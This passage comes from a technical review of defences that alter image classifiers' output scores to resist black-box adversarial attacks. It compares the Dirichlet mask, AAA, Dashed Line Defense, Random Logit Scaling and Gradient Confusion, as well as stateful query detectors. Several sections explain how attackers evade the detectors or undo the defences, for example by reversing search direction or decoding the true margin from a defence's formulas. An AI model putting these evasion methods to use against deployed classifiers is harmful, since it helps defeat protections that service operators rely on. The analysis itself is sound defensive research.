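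An attacker who can make some queries can use them alongside the substitute. PARS-OPT, the method by Xu and colleagues in the table above, takes the substitute's gradient as one candidate direction alongside several random ones, then uses labels from the target to measure how much each one helps. Xu and colleagues tested it in untargeted attacks on CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text. With 10,000 queries, the method succeeded on 30.7% of pictures without a substitute, 65.8% with one and 78.8% with two.

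### Can the service catch the attacker?

Queries cost money and leave a record, which can help a defender. The cost is a weak deterrent to untargeted attacks, since the 180 queries that Liu and colleagues needed on average would cost 43 cents at the 2018 price. It matters more for targeted attacks, where a service could also limit the number of queries per account.

The trail of queries is more promising, since most of these attacks send long runs of nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes several detectors that look for such runs. Some compare each new picture with earlier ones from the same account or from all users. Another flags a series of queries in which the two highest scores are almost equal, because a search along a boundary produces this pattern. The mask wouldn't hinder this detector, which runs inside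 the service and uses the true scores. But by the time an attacker's queries are that close to the boundary, the attack may be about to succeed.

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) also detects attacks, using the way the queries change. HopSkipJump adds fresh random noise to the same picture for each query. If three successive noise patterns are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the changes between queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random patterns with thousands of values are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length. Because u₂ appears in the two changes with opposite signs, the angle between them is always close to 120 degrees. For NES, which sends its noise in opposite pairs, the angle is 135 degrees. Ordinary users are unlikely to produce either pattern. In one test, the detector caught every HopSkipJump attack from only 16 queries. When the attackers mixed in many unrelated pictures,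 an extended version still caught about 99% or more of the attacks by HopSkipJump, NES and a third method.

These results don't hold for every attack. Ali, Azad and colleagues retested three recent detectors in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The detectors' designers had reported complete protection against the strongest known evasion method. Square Attack changes its picture in blocks and doesn't produce the angles that one of the detectors relies on. It succeeded on more than 99% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures protected by that detector, which flagged fewer than 1% of the queries.

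The toughest of the three, AdvQDet, compares a compact description of each picture with those of earlier queries. It flagged over 99% of Square Attack's queries and limited the standard version's success rate to 4.5%, with every success coming on the first query, before there was anything to compare. Ali and colleagues then designed an attack whose successive queries look less alike. With changes of up to 0.05 per colour value, it succeeded on 21% of pictures in one run and 39% after nine restarts. When the service also cropped each picture at random, these figures fell to 11% and 21.5%. Good detection can therefore make an attack much harder, but it falls well short of complete protection.

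False alarms are a bigger problem with traffic signs, on which Bakos and colleagues tested the mask. Ali and colleagues ran AdvQDet on the same German signs and counted how often it mistook a sign for a repeat of one from a different class. At a looser setting, this happened with 91% of signs for a speed limit of 30 and 16% of stop signs. At a stricter setting, the rates fell to 32% and 0.5%, but the rate for a speed limit of 80 was still 73%. A real camera would also send many similar frames in a row. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* notes that detectors based on similarity may flag stills from security cameras as an attack for this reason.

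Detection works best against attackers who need many queries, so the mask may help a little by forcing targeted attackers onto slower methods, which give a detector more queries to examine. It gives no such help against an untargeted attacker who minimises the top score, since SimBA sends the same queries with or without the mask. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack is also hard to detect because it needs few queries, and Blacklight detected none of its attacks. A transfer attack leaves no run of queries to detect, and Ali and colleagues point out that these detectors were never designed to stop one.

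## Do other ways of altering scores hold up better?

An attacker can get around the Dirichlet mask by following the top score, which the mask leaves unchanged. Most other score-altering defences change the top score too, so they should hold up better against an untargeted attacker who does this. But few researchers have tried attacks designed for the newest of these defences, and judging by their formulas, an attacker who knows the design could undo two of them.

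| Defence | What it changes | Top score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Noise Defense (2021) | Adds random noise to the picture | Altered | May change |
| Boundary Defense (2022) | Adds random noise to the scores of uncertain pictures | Exact above a threshold | May change |
| AAA (2022) | Reshapes the margin by a fixed rule | Altered | Kept |
| Randomised features (2024) | Adds random noise inside the network | Altered | May change |
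| Dirichlet mask (2024) | Replaces every score except the top one | Exact | Kept |
| Dashed Line Defense (2026) | Replaces the margin by a fixed rule full of jumps | Altered | Kept |
| Random Logit Scaling (2026) | Multiplies all the logits by one random number | Altered | Kept |
| Gradient Confusion Defense (2026) | Adjusts the scores to point the attacker the wrong way | Altered | Kept |

### Adding noise

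Random Noise Defense adds a little random noise to every image before classifying it. The noise disturbs all the scores, but it can also change the label. Dashtbani and colleagues found that a noise level of 0.02 lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by 3.4 points, and Square Attack still succeeded on 79% of images. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) report in *Closing the Gap* that a heavier noise level of 0.07 lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 30% and improves robustness against a strong label-only attack by only about 13%.

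Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tried to avoid this drawback by adding noise only for inputs that are likely to be part of an attack. If the top score is above a threshold, the service returns the true scores. Otherwise it adds independent normal noise to every score and clips the results to between 0 and 1. Few ordinary pictures get very low top scores, but a targeted attack usually has to pass through a stage where the top score is low because the original class has lost its lead and the target class hasn't yet gained one.

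With a threshold of 0.3 and a noise level of 0.1, Aithal and Li's defence cut the success rate of targeted SimBA on ImageNet from 96.5% to 2%, and that of targeted NES from 100% to 8%. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Because the noise can also change the label, the defence stopped every HopSkipJump attack in the same 100-image test. But Aithal and Li gave their adaptive attackers only larger query budgets and different step sizes. They didn't test averaging scores over repeated queries, which is the obvious response to random noise.

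Zimmer and colleagues apply the same idea to other defences, switching them on only for pictures whose top score is low. A label-only attacker can hardly avoid such pictures, since the top score is at most 0.5 on the boundary between two classes.

The randomised-features defence adds noise inside the network, at the output of the second-to-last layer. Dashtbani and colleagues had to tune the noise level for each classifier, and their settings ranged from 0.35 for VGG-16 to 3.0 for ResNet-50.

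### Bending the margin

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a non-random defence called AAA. It aims to make a good step look bad to the attacker. It works on the logit margin, L, the top logit minus the second-highest. For the cat photo, with logits of 5.886 for "cat" and 3.466 for "dog", L is 2.42. The label changes when L reaches zero.

AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and finds the midpoint, c, of the interval that contains L. It then calculates a false margin to show the attacker. With the standard settings, the two versions of the rule are:

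- AAA-linear: 2c − L
- AAA-sine: L − 4.2 × sin(π(L − c)/3)

The cat photo lies in the interval from 0 to 6, so c is 3. The table shows an attacker making steady progress towards the boundary.

| True margin | AAA-linear shows | AAA-sine shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.42 | 3.58 | 4.82 |
| 2.05 | 3.95 | 5.57 |
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 2.60 |

Under AAA-linear, each of these steps appears to set the attack back, so an ordinary attacker would reject them all. AAA-sine misleads the attacker only in the middle of each interval, between true margins of about 1.7 and 4.3 in this case. Near the ends, the margin it reports moves in the same direction as the true margin.

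The service still has to produce a full set of scores that fits the false margin. It does this by adjusting the logits in up to 100 rounds of numerical optimisation. These rounds also pull the top score towards a corrected estimate of the classifier's confidence, so that score is no longer exact but isn't arbitrary.

Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28, allowing attacks to change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, the classifier was right on 0.1% of pictures with no defence, 49.2% with Random Noise Defense and 80.6% with AAA. In a targeted version of the attack, AAA raised accuracy from 2.8% to 91.6%. Under SimBA, whose published form the Dirichlet mask would not affect, it raised accuracy from 4.0% to 83.4%.

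They also ran Square Attack with cross-entropy in place of the margin loss, the change that defeats the mask. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that was already somewhat robust, AAA raised accuracy under this attack from 71.2% to 82.6%. This is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how well AAA would protect an ordinary classifier against the same attack.

### Reversing direction

AAA-linear makes good steps look bad, so an attacker can exploit it by accepting steps that look bad. When Chen and colleagues tried this, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. The sine version stayed above 76% in the same test, whether the attacker went the opposite way or searched in both directions. They concluded that it could withstand adaptive attackers, but 100 queries is a very short test.

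In 2026, two groups independently found that a more patient attacker can beat it. Dashtbani and colleagues call their version the Pendulum attack, and Fu and colleagues describe nearly the same procedure:

1. The attacker runs Square Attack as usual, keeping steps that lower the shown margin.
2. After a fixed number of failures in a row, the attacker switches to keeping steps that raise it.
3. After the same number of failures in that direction, the attacker switches back, and repeats this until the label changes or the queries run out.

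Suppose the cat photo starts at a true margin of 2.42 under AAA-sine. Lowering the shown margin leads the attacker the wrong way, to a true margin of about 4.3, where the shown margin reaches a low point of 0.19. An ordinary attack gets stuck there. The Pendulum attack instead raises the shown margin until it peaks at 5.81, at a true margin of about 1.7. It then lowers the shown margin again, which leads either back to the low point or on to a change of label, so the attacker may need several swings.

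Dashtbani and colleagues made Square Attack reverse after ten failures, which raised its success rate against AAA-sine on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%. The successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for the ordinary version. Fu and colleagues reversed after 23 failures and allowed 2,500 queries per ImageNet image. A RegNet-Y classifier's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% with AAA-linear.

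AAA still makes the attack need far more queries. But an attacker who knows about AAA can recover most of the lost success rate with a small change to the attack software, without knowing the interval length or any other setting.

### Breaking the curve into strips

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to resist this reversal. They reasoned that any smooth curve gives the attacker stretches with a reliable direction, so they replaced AAA's curve with one that jumps between two lines. It also works on the logit margin and uses intervals of length τ. If b is the bottom of the interval and r is how far L lies above it, the service shows one of two values:

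- upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)r
- lower line: b + hτ − hr

With the paper's settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the upper and lower lines are b + 1.8 + 0.7r and b + 1.8 − 0.3r. The service divides each interval into 50 narrow strips and alternates between the two lines from one strip to the next. A better picture gets a lower margin on the upper line, as it should, but a higher margin on the lower line.

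Here is what an ordinary attacker would see on the cat photo, with b equal to 0:

| Candidate's true margin | Line | Shown margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.42 (start) | Upper | 3.49 | – |
| 2.30 | Lower | 1.11 | Keep |
| 2.20 | Upper | 3.34 | Reject |
| 2.05 | Lower | 1.19 | Reject |
| 2.55 | Lower | 1.04 | Keep |

Once the attacker accepts the candidate at 2.30, every further improvement looks worse until the label changes. The attacker then starts to drift backwards. Reversing direction doesn't solve this, because a jump to the upper line can trap an attacker who is trying to raise the margin.

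Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on an ordinary attack's chance of success against a random version of the defence, which picks the upper line with probability p for every query. The proof covers pictures whose true margin starts at τ or more. If every step changes the margin by less than ε, the attack succeeds with probability at most p raised to the whole-number part of (τ − ε)/ε. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000, even with unlimited queries. In practice, Square Attack can change the margin by much more than 0.5 in one step, and its success rate was far higher.

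The service changes only the top logit. This is roughly the opposite of the Dirichlet mask, which keeps the top score and replaces the rest.

Fu and colleagues attacked the defended classifiers with four versions of Square Attack. The first was the ordinary attack, and the second reversed direction. The third accepted worse-looking candidates half the time to avoid getting stuck. The fourth used simulated annealing, which accepts such candidates often at first and less often later. The table shows the accuracy of RegNet-Y on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it originally classified correctly.

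| Attack | No defence | Random Noise Defense (0.02) | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reversing | 6.9% | 58.2% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Accepting half of the worse candidates | 32.4% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line Defense kept 66.3% accuracy in its worst case, well ahead of the other defences in theirs, but this mostly reflects the weakness of the attack that did best against it, simulated annealing. Fu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the defence withstands adaptive attacks. However, simulated annealing left even the undefended classifier with 61.5% accuracy, so the defence added less than 5 points. The attack is weak because it begins almost as a random walk. At its starting temperature of 25, it accepts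 a candidate that raises the margin by 1 about 96% of the time.

The formulas allow a much stronger attack, in which an attacker who knows τ and h recovers the exact margin from every reply, without extra queries and without knowing where the strips are. The shown margin always stays in the same interval as the true margin, so the attacker knows which interval to use. Within an interval, the upper line never falls below b + 1.8 and the lower line never rises above it. A shown margin of 3.49 must therefore come from the upper line, so the true margin is (3.49 − 1.8)/0.7, or 2.42. A shown margin of 1.11 must come from the lower line, so the true margin is (1.8 − 1.11)/0.3, or 2.30.

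Fu and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem. They advise against the random version because an attacker could repeat a query, about five times on average, until both lines had appeared, and then use the higher value. An attacker who knows the two settings needs only one reply to decode the margin in either version. A service could keep the settings secret, but they are only two numbers, and an attacker could probably estimate them by gradually blending two pictures and watching how the margin jumps. Fu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who decodes the margin.

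### Scaling the logits at random

Random Logit Scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, is the simplest of the three defences from 2026. For every query, the service draws a random factor s uniformly between a lower and an upper limit and multiplies all the logits by it before calculating the scores. Since s is positive, the classes stay in the same order, so the label never changes. A factor below 1 evens out the scores, while a factor above 1 makes the classifier look more certain.

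| Factor | cat | dog | truck | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.581 | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.408 |
| 1 (true scores) | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.0025 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.000008 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 1.000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.000 |

The random factor changes the margin loss far more than a typical attack step does. It also changes the top score, so minimising that score doesn't help the attacker. As with the mask, a reading that is low by chance can stall an ordinary attack.

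In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Square Attack's success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 59.9% with factors between 0.5 and 10, and to 43.1% with factors between 0.5 and 1,000. In another experiment on all 10,000 test images, the rates for the same two ranges were 69.3% and 53.0%. This gap of about ten points is too large to come from the choice of images alone, and the paper doesn't explain it.

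Drawing factors from the wider range is almost the same as returning no scores. About 95% of its factors are above 50. With a factor of 50, the "dog" score for the cat photo would be around 10⁻⁵³, too small for a single-precision number to represent. If the service returns scores rather than logits, the attacker will nearly always see 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest.

An attacker's natural response to a random factor is to average several replies. The next table shows Square Attack's success rate by the number of replies averaged for each candidate. The first three columns of results come from 2,000 images and the last three from a separate experiment on 1,000 images. Dashtbani and colleagues test "Noise on logits" under the name Boundary Defense, but they don't mention the threshold that limited the original defence to images the classifier was uncertain about.

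| Defence | 1 reply | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Random Noise Defense, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Random Noise Defense, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
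| Noise on logits | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Randomised features | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |

With ten replies per candidate, the attacks succeeded on 43% to 55% of images against Random Logit Scaling and on 70% to 83% against the noise defences. With 25 or more, they succeeded on 62% to 76% against Random Logit Scaling. The jump from 42.5% to 75.7% in the second row is so large that the two experiments probably differed in more than the images. Still, averaging works against this defence if the attacker can make enough queries.

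It may not be necessary, though. The same factor multiplies every logit, so it cancels out when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. For the cat photo, cat's logit is 2.42 above dog's and 5.886 above truck's, so the ratio is 0.411 whatever the factor. If a step changes the scores to 0.89 for cat and 0.09 for dog, the ratio falls to 0.390, and the attacker can see this from a single reply. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the cat and dog scores are equal.

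An attacker could therefore minimise this ratio, perhaps using the average of the other classes in place of "truck". In the setting that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the service returns the scaled logits, so the ratio is exact. If it returned scores instead, the attacker could recover the differences from their logarithms, as long as the small scores hadn't been rounded to zero. Neither they nor the later group that tested Random Logit Scaling tried this attack. They tested averaging, which treats the whole reply as noisy even though part of it is exact.

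### Steering the attacker's gradient

Gradient Confusion Defense, by Javeri and colleagues, has no randomness to average out. It uses the inside of the classifier to work out which direction an attacker would like to find, and then alters the scores to suggest a different one. If f is the true margin loss and f̃ is the one the attacker sees, the defence looks for scores that minimise

⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩

This is the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive when they point in roughly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. The altered scores may differ from the true ones by at most 0.5 in total, so roughly a quarter of the probability can move between classes.

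Solving this exactly is circular, because the false gradient depends on the scores that the service is trying to choose. The defence uses an approximation:

1. It calculates g, which says how the true margin depends on each logit, and the Jacobian J, which says how each logit depends on each colour value.
2. It calculates the most misleading direction, −JᵀJg.
3. It searches for scores whose own margin depends on the logits in a way that matches this direction as closely as the distortion limit allows.
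4. It rescales the scores to add up to one and corrects them if the top class has changed.

To save time on ImageNet, the defence adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores before rescaling, but the calculations still add about 15% to the time the classifier takes. It also needs access to the model's internals, whereas the mask needs only the model's scores.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with 1,000 queries per image, Square Attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against Gradient Confusion, 43.4% against AAA-sine and 47.3% against Random Logit Scaling. The order sometimes changed on ImageNet. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against Gradient Confusion and 26.7% against AAA-sine.

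Javeri and colleagues also measured the angle between the false and true directions during attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images. It averaged 25 to 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA, well short of the more than 90 degrees needed to reverse the attacker's direction. For small steps in random directions, the share the attacker misjudges is the angle divided by 180, or about 15% here. But the errors are consistent, so repeating a query doesn't correct them.

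In their worst-case comparison, Javeri and colleagues combined Square Attack separately with averaging and with the Pendulum attack, and used the result of whichever did better against each defence. They tested 1,000 ImageNet images on ViT-B/16.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Worse of the two for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
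| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Gradient Confusion comes out best, but 30.1% isn't its worst case, because the ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against it on the same model. Counting that result shrinks its lead over Random Logit Scaling from 6 points to about 2, which is too small to mean much with 1,000 images.

Neither attack was designed for Gradient Confusion. Averaging is meant for random defences and only wastes queries against a fixed rule, while the Pendulum attack is meant for AAA's wavy curve. A proper adaptive test would start from how Gradient Confusion works, for instance by trying an objective other than the margin loss it is built to distort. The comparison shows that two existing attacks don't easily beat Gradient Confusion, but it doesn't test an attack designed for it.

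### Why the results are hard to compare

The people who propose a defence usually test it themselves, choose the settings of its rivals and decide which attacks to run. AAA is the only defence that several other groups have tested with adaptive attacks, and it did much worse in those tests than in its designers' tests. Javeri and colleagues ran the one further test of Random Logit Scaling, but they work at the same university as its designers and share one co-author with them. Dashed Line Defense appears in neither of the two later comparisons.

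The classifier and query budget also matter a lot. The next table shows how often the ordinary Square Attack beat AAA-sine with the same limit of 0.05 per colour value.

| Tested by | Classifier and pictures | Query budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 45.8% |
| Javeri and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 43.4% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10,000 | 57.2% |
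| Javeri and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 47.1% |
| Javeri and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 26.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,500 | 47.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | RegNet-Y, ImageNet | 2,500 | 38.3% |
| Fu and colleagues | MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 2,500 | 29.5% |

The success rate for the same defence ranges from 27% to 57%, so a defence that scores 35% in one paper could be better or worse than one that scores 45% in another. Comparisons within a single paper are safer, but they still depend on whether the attacks suit each defence equally well.

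### Where this leaves the Dirichlet mask

None of the three comparisons from 2026 includes the Dirichlet mask, so we can only compare its design with those of the other defences. The four defences that reshape or rescale the scores all distort the margin loss and alter the top score. The mask leaves the top score unchanged, which is its main disadvantage against untargeted attackers. Getting past AAA-sine took thousands of queries in the Pendulum tests, but the mask probably hardly slows an attacker who minimises the top score.

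The mask may have the advantage against targeted attackers. Dashed Line Defense leaves the "truck" and "dog" logits exact, so an attacker can see whether truck is gaining on dog. Random Logit Scaling preserves the order of the classes and the ratios between their gaps. The mask removes all of this information, and decoding can't recover it. But Fu and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results provide little evidence about targeted ones, where the mask should do best.

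A service could also scale the logits at random and then apply the mask. The attacker would see a distorted top score and have no other real scores to help cancel out the random factor. Averaging over repeated queries would still work, so an attack would need more queries but would remain possible. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it would leave honest users with hardly any usable scores.

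### Changing the classifier itself

Defences that preserve the label don't correct the classifier's mistakes, so label-only and transfer attacks can still exploit them. Adversarial training changes the classifier by adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to its training data. Attackers must then alter an input more to fool it, whether the classifier returns scores or only labels.

Chen and colleagues compared this with AAA on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy before and after 2,500 queries of Square Attack. The adversarially trained classifier learned from examples that changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, the same limit as in the third and fourth columns. The last column instead uses a generous limit on the total change.

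| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Untargeted | Targeted | Untargeted, total change up to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| AAA-linear | 94.8% | 80.6% | 91.6% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Both | 87.0% | 80.1% | 86.1% | 73.7% |

AAA looks better than adversarial training here and doesn't reduce accuracy. But the attacker in this test doesn't know about AAA, and AAA-linear's protection largely disappears once the attacker reverses direction. Adversarial training doesn't depend on misleading the attacker, but it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 77.1% to 66.3% on ImageNet. The last column also shows that adversarial training can protect poorly against a kind of change the classifier wasn't trained on. These figures date from 2022, and newer training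 methods may do better.

Some published comparisons make adversarial training look much worse than it is. Aithal and Li report that HopSkipJump succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images against six classifiers built to be robust, but on only 7% with Boundary Defense. They count an attack as successful however much it changes the image, so their measure ignores the bigger changes that a robust classifier is supposed to force the attacker to make.

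Adversarial training also works alongside defences that alter the scores. In the last column of the table, accuracy was 25.2% with adversarial training alone and 73.7% with AAA added. The Dirichlet mask could also be added to an adversarially trained classifier, but only the training would protect it against an attacker who follows the top score.

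## What does the mask cost honest users, and what else does it protect?

Bakos and colleagues argue that the mask keeps the classifier accurate for legitimate users, which is true for those who read only the label. Services return scores because some users want more than the label, and what those users lose depends on which scores they need.

### What users keep

The mask leaves the label and the top score unchanged, so anything a user calculates from those two alone still works. The most important example is a rejection threshold. A clinic might accept a classifier's answer only when the top score is at least 0.95 and send every other scan to a doctor. The mask doesn't change which scans go to the doctor.

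The mask also preserves the calibration of the top score. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it labels about 80% of pictures correctly when its top score is about 0.80. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups pictures by top score, takes the gap between the average top score and the share of correct labels in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. It does not use the other scores.

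Both points assume that the user's software reads the label field, because a random score can exceed the top score when the top score is below 0.5.

### What users lose

The table shows what a user can still learn about the cat photo, whose true scores are 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.0025 for each of the other eight classes.

| What the user wants to know | True answer | Answer under the mask |
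|---|---|---|
| Label | cat | cat, always |
| Top score | 0.90 | 0.90, always |
| Runner-up | dog | dog in one reply out of nine |
| Is "dog" likelier than "truck"? | Yes, 32 times | Yes in half of the replies |
| Gap between the first two classes | 0.82 | 0.87 on average |
| Entropy | 0.42 | 0.51 on average |

The mask makes lists of the most likely classes much less accurate. With 1,000 classes, any given class other than the top one has a 4 in 999 chance of appearing in the next four places. Suppose a classifier ranks the right answer first for 80% of pictures and in the top five for 95%. Under the mask, top-five accuracy drops to about 80.1%, so a top-five list is hardly better than the label alone.

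The mask only slightly distorts the gap between the top two scores for the cat photo, but it can distort it a lot for a difficult picture. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes gives 0.55 to a speed limit of 30 and 0.40 to a speed limit of 80. The mask spreads the remaining 0.45 over the other 42 classes, and the largest of them gets about 0.05 on average, so the gap appears to be about 0.50 instead of 0.15. A program that flags images for a second look whenever the gap is below 0.20 would almost never flag this one. A threshold on the top score would still work, but someone would have to know to change the rule.

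Some methods use this gap to recognise pictures unlike anything in the training data, because such pictures tend to have a smaller gap. Dashtbani and colleagues raise this as a weakness of their own defence, Random Logit Scaling, but it applies to the mask too.

Entropy, in the last row of the table, measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. For example, two photos might both have a top score of 0.50, but in the first "dog" has 0.46 and the other eight classes share the rest, while in the second the nine remaining classes have equal scores. Their true entropies are 0.92 and 1.79, so a user can tell whether the classifier's doubt is mostly between two classes or spread over all of them. Under the mask, both photos have an average entropy of 1.61 and the user can't tell them apart.

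### How a small change can destroy the ranking

A natural way to measure the damage is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores. The mask keeps the top score p fixed and only redistributes the remaining 1 − p, so this distance is at most 2(1 − p). For the cat photo, the limit is 0.20.

The expected change is a bit smaller. If a class has a true share a of the remainder, the average absolute difference between a and its random share is

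a − 1/9 + (2/9)(1 − a)⁹

This comes to 0.689 for "dog", whose share is 0.80, and 0.091 for each of the eight minor classes. These nine values sum to 1.416, and multiplying that by the remaining 0.10 gives a total change of about 0.14.

Random Logit Scaling usually changes this photo's scores more than the mask does. When its scaling factor is between 2 and 10, as in 84% of draws from the narrower of its two main ranges, the total change is between 0.18 and 0.20. But it still ranks "dog" second in every reply, whereas the mask loses the ranking completely.

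The contrast is even sharper for confident classifiers. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) measured the total probability that three image classifiers assign to the classes below the top one. The median was 0.006 on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), 0.0004 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and 0.0000008 on CIFAR-10. On the median CIFAR-10 picture, the mask could therefore change the scores by less than two millionths in total and still put the other nine classes in random order.

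Users probably don't need the runner-up for most such pictures. They need it when the classifier is uncertain, which is also when the mask can scramble the most probability. The top score was less than about 2.7 times the runner-up's for 13.4% of pictures on CIFAR-100, 9.4% on Tiny-ImageNet and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

### Distortion and calibration under other defences

Two groups used different measures of how much other defences distort the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues took the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ℓ2) for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Javeri and colleagues summed the absolute changes (ℓ1) for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The last column gives the expected calibration error of the ResNet-18 that Dashtbani and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

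| Defence | Average ℓ2 change, CIFAR-10 | Average ℓ1 change, ImageNet | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Random Noise Defense, 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.11 | 3.0% |
| Noise on logits | 0.024 | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| Randomised features | 0.028 | – | 2.7% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.022 | 0.33 | 4.0% |
| AAA-sine | – | 0.28 | 2.2% |
| Gradient Confusion | – | 0.58 | – |

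Random Logit Scaling has the smallest distortion in the first column and the second largest in the next. The two columns use different pictures and classifiers, and they also measure distortion differently. A defence that makes many tiny changes can look drastic by ℓ1 distance but harmless by ℓ2. For example, if it changes 1,000 scores by 0.0005 each, the ℓ1 distance is 0.5 but the ℓ2 distance is only about 0.016.

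Gradient Confusion's average of 0.58 is above the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set for it, probably because the defence rescales the scores, and sometimes corrects the top class, after enforcing the limit.

Nobody seems to have published such figures for the Dirichlet mask. Its calibration error would be 2.7%, the same as with no defence, because the calculation uses only the label and the top score, which the mask leaves unchanged. We can also estimate its ℓ2 distortion from the ResNet-18's accuracy, which was 95.5% on test pictures. The network's average top score can't differ from its accuracy by more than the calibration error, so if it was overconfident, as most such networks are, its average top score was at most 98.2%. If the average was close to 98.2%, the other classes shared about 0.018 on average, and the ℓ2 change would average at most 0.025.

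The mask would therefore probably do well in this table, even though it destroys the ranking of every class below first place. Distortion alone doesn't reliably show whether scores are still useful. A fairer comparison would also report how often the runner-up and the top five stay the same.

AAA has a lower calibration error than the undefended classifier because it corrects the top score. So altering scores doesn't have to make them less reliable, though the mask makes no such correction.

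Ullah and Khojasteh use a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each true score to the returned one and averages the results, weighted by the true scores. Their defence, ADS-C, is meant to stop people from copying a classifier, and at its recommended setting the divergence is 0.8 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100. For the cat photo, the mask's expected divergence is 0.18. Ullah and Khojasteh say ADS-C does no harm to users because it never changes the label, but acknowledge that it does harm anyone who needs the whole set of scores.

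### Are random scores worse than no scores?

A service that returned only "cat, 0.90" would withhold the same information as the mask, but its users would know that the other scores were missing. A masked reply looks complete, so a medical program that lists the three most likely diagnoses will show one real answer and two random ones without warning. A careful tester might notice that the list changes when the same scan is submitted twice, but a doctor who submits each scan once would not.

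The random numbers add protection only against attackers who take them as real. If the service warns users about the mask in its documentation, attackers can read the warning too, and the service loses that protection.

The mask lets software written for a full set of scores keep running. Dividing the remainder equally would do the same, and users would be much less likely to mistake ten scores, nine of them identical, for real ones. Random scores therefore seem worse for honest users than either equal scores or none.

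The mask is faster than AAA because it needs only one random number per class, while AAA runs an optimisation for every picture. Dashtbani and colleagues consider that optimisation step a problem for uses such as self-driving cars.

### Does the mask hide who was in the training data?

Attackers also use scores for membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular item was in a classifier's training data. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an attacker who learns that a patient's record helped to train a medical classifier may also learn the patient's diagnosis.

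In the standard attack, the attacker trains a similar classifier on their own data, so they know which items were in its training set. They collect its scores for items inside and outside that set, train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then apply it to the target's scores.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Purifier*, describe three differences that such attacks exploit:

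- Training items often get a higher top score. The mask returns this score exactly.
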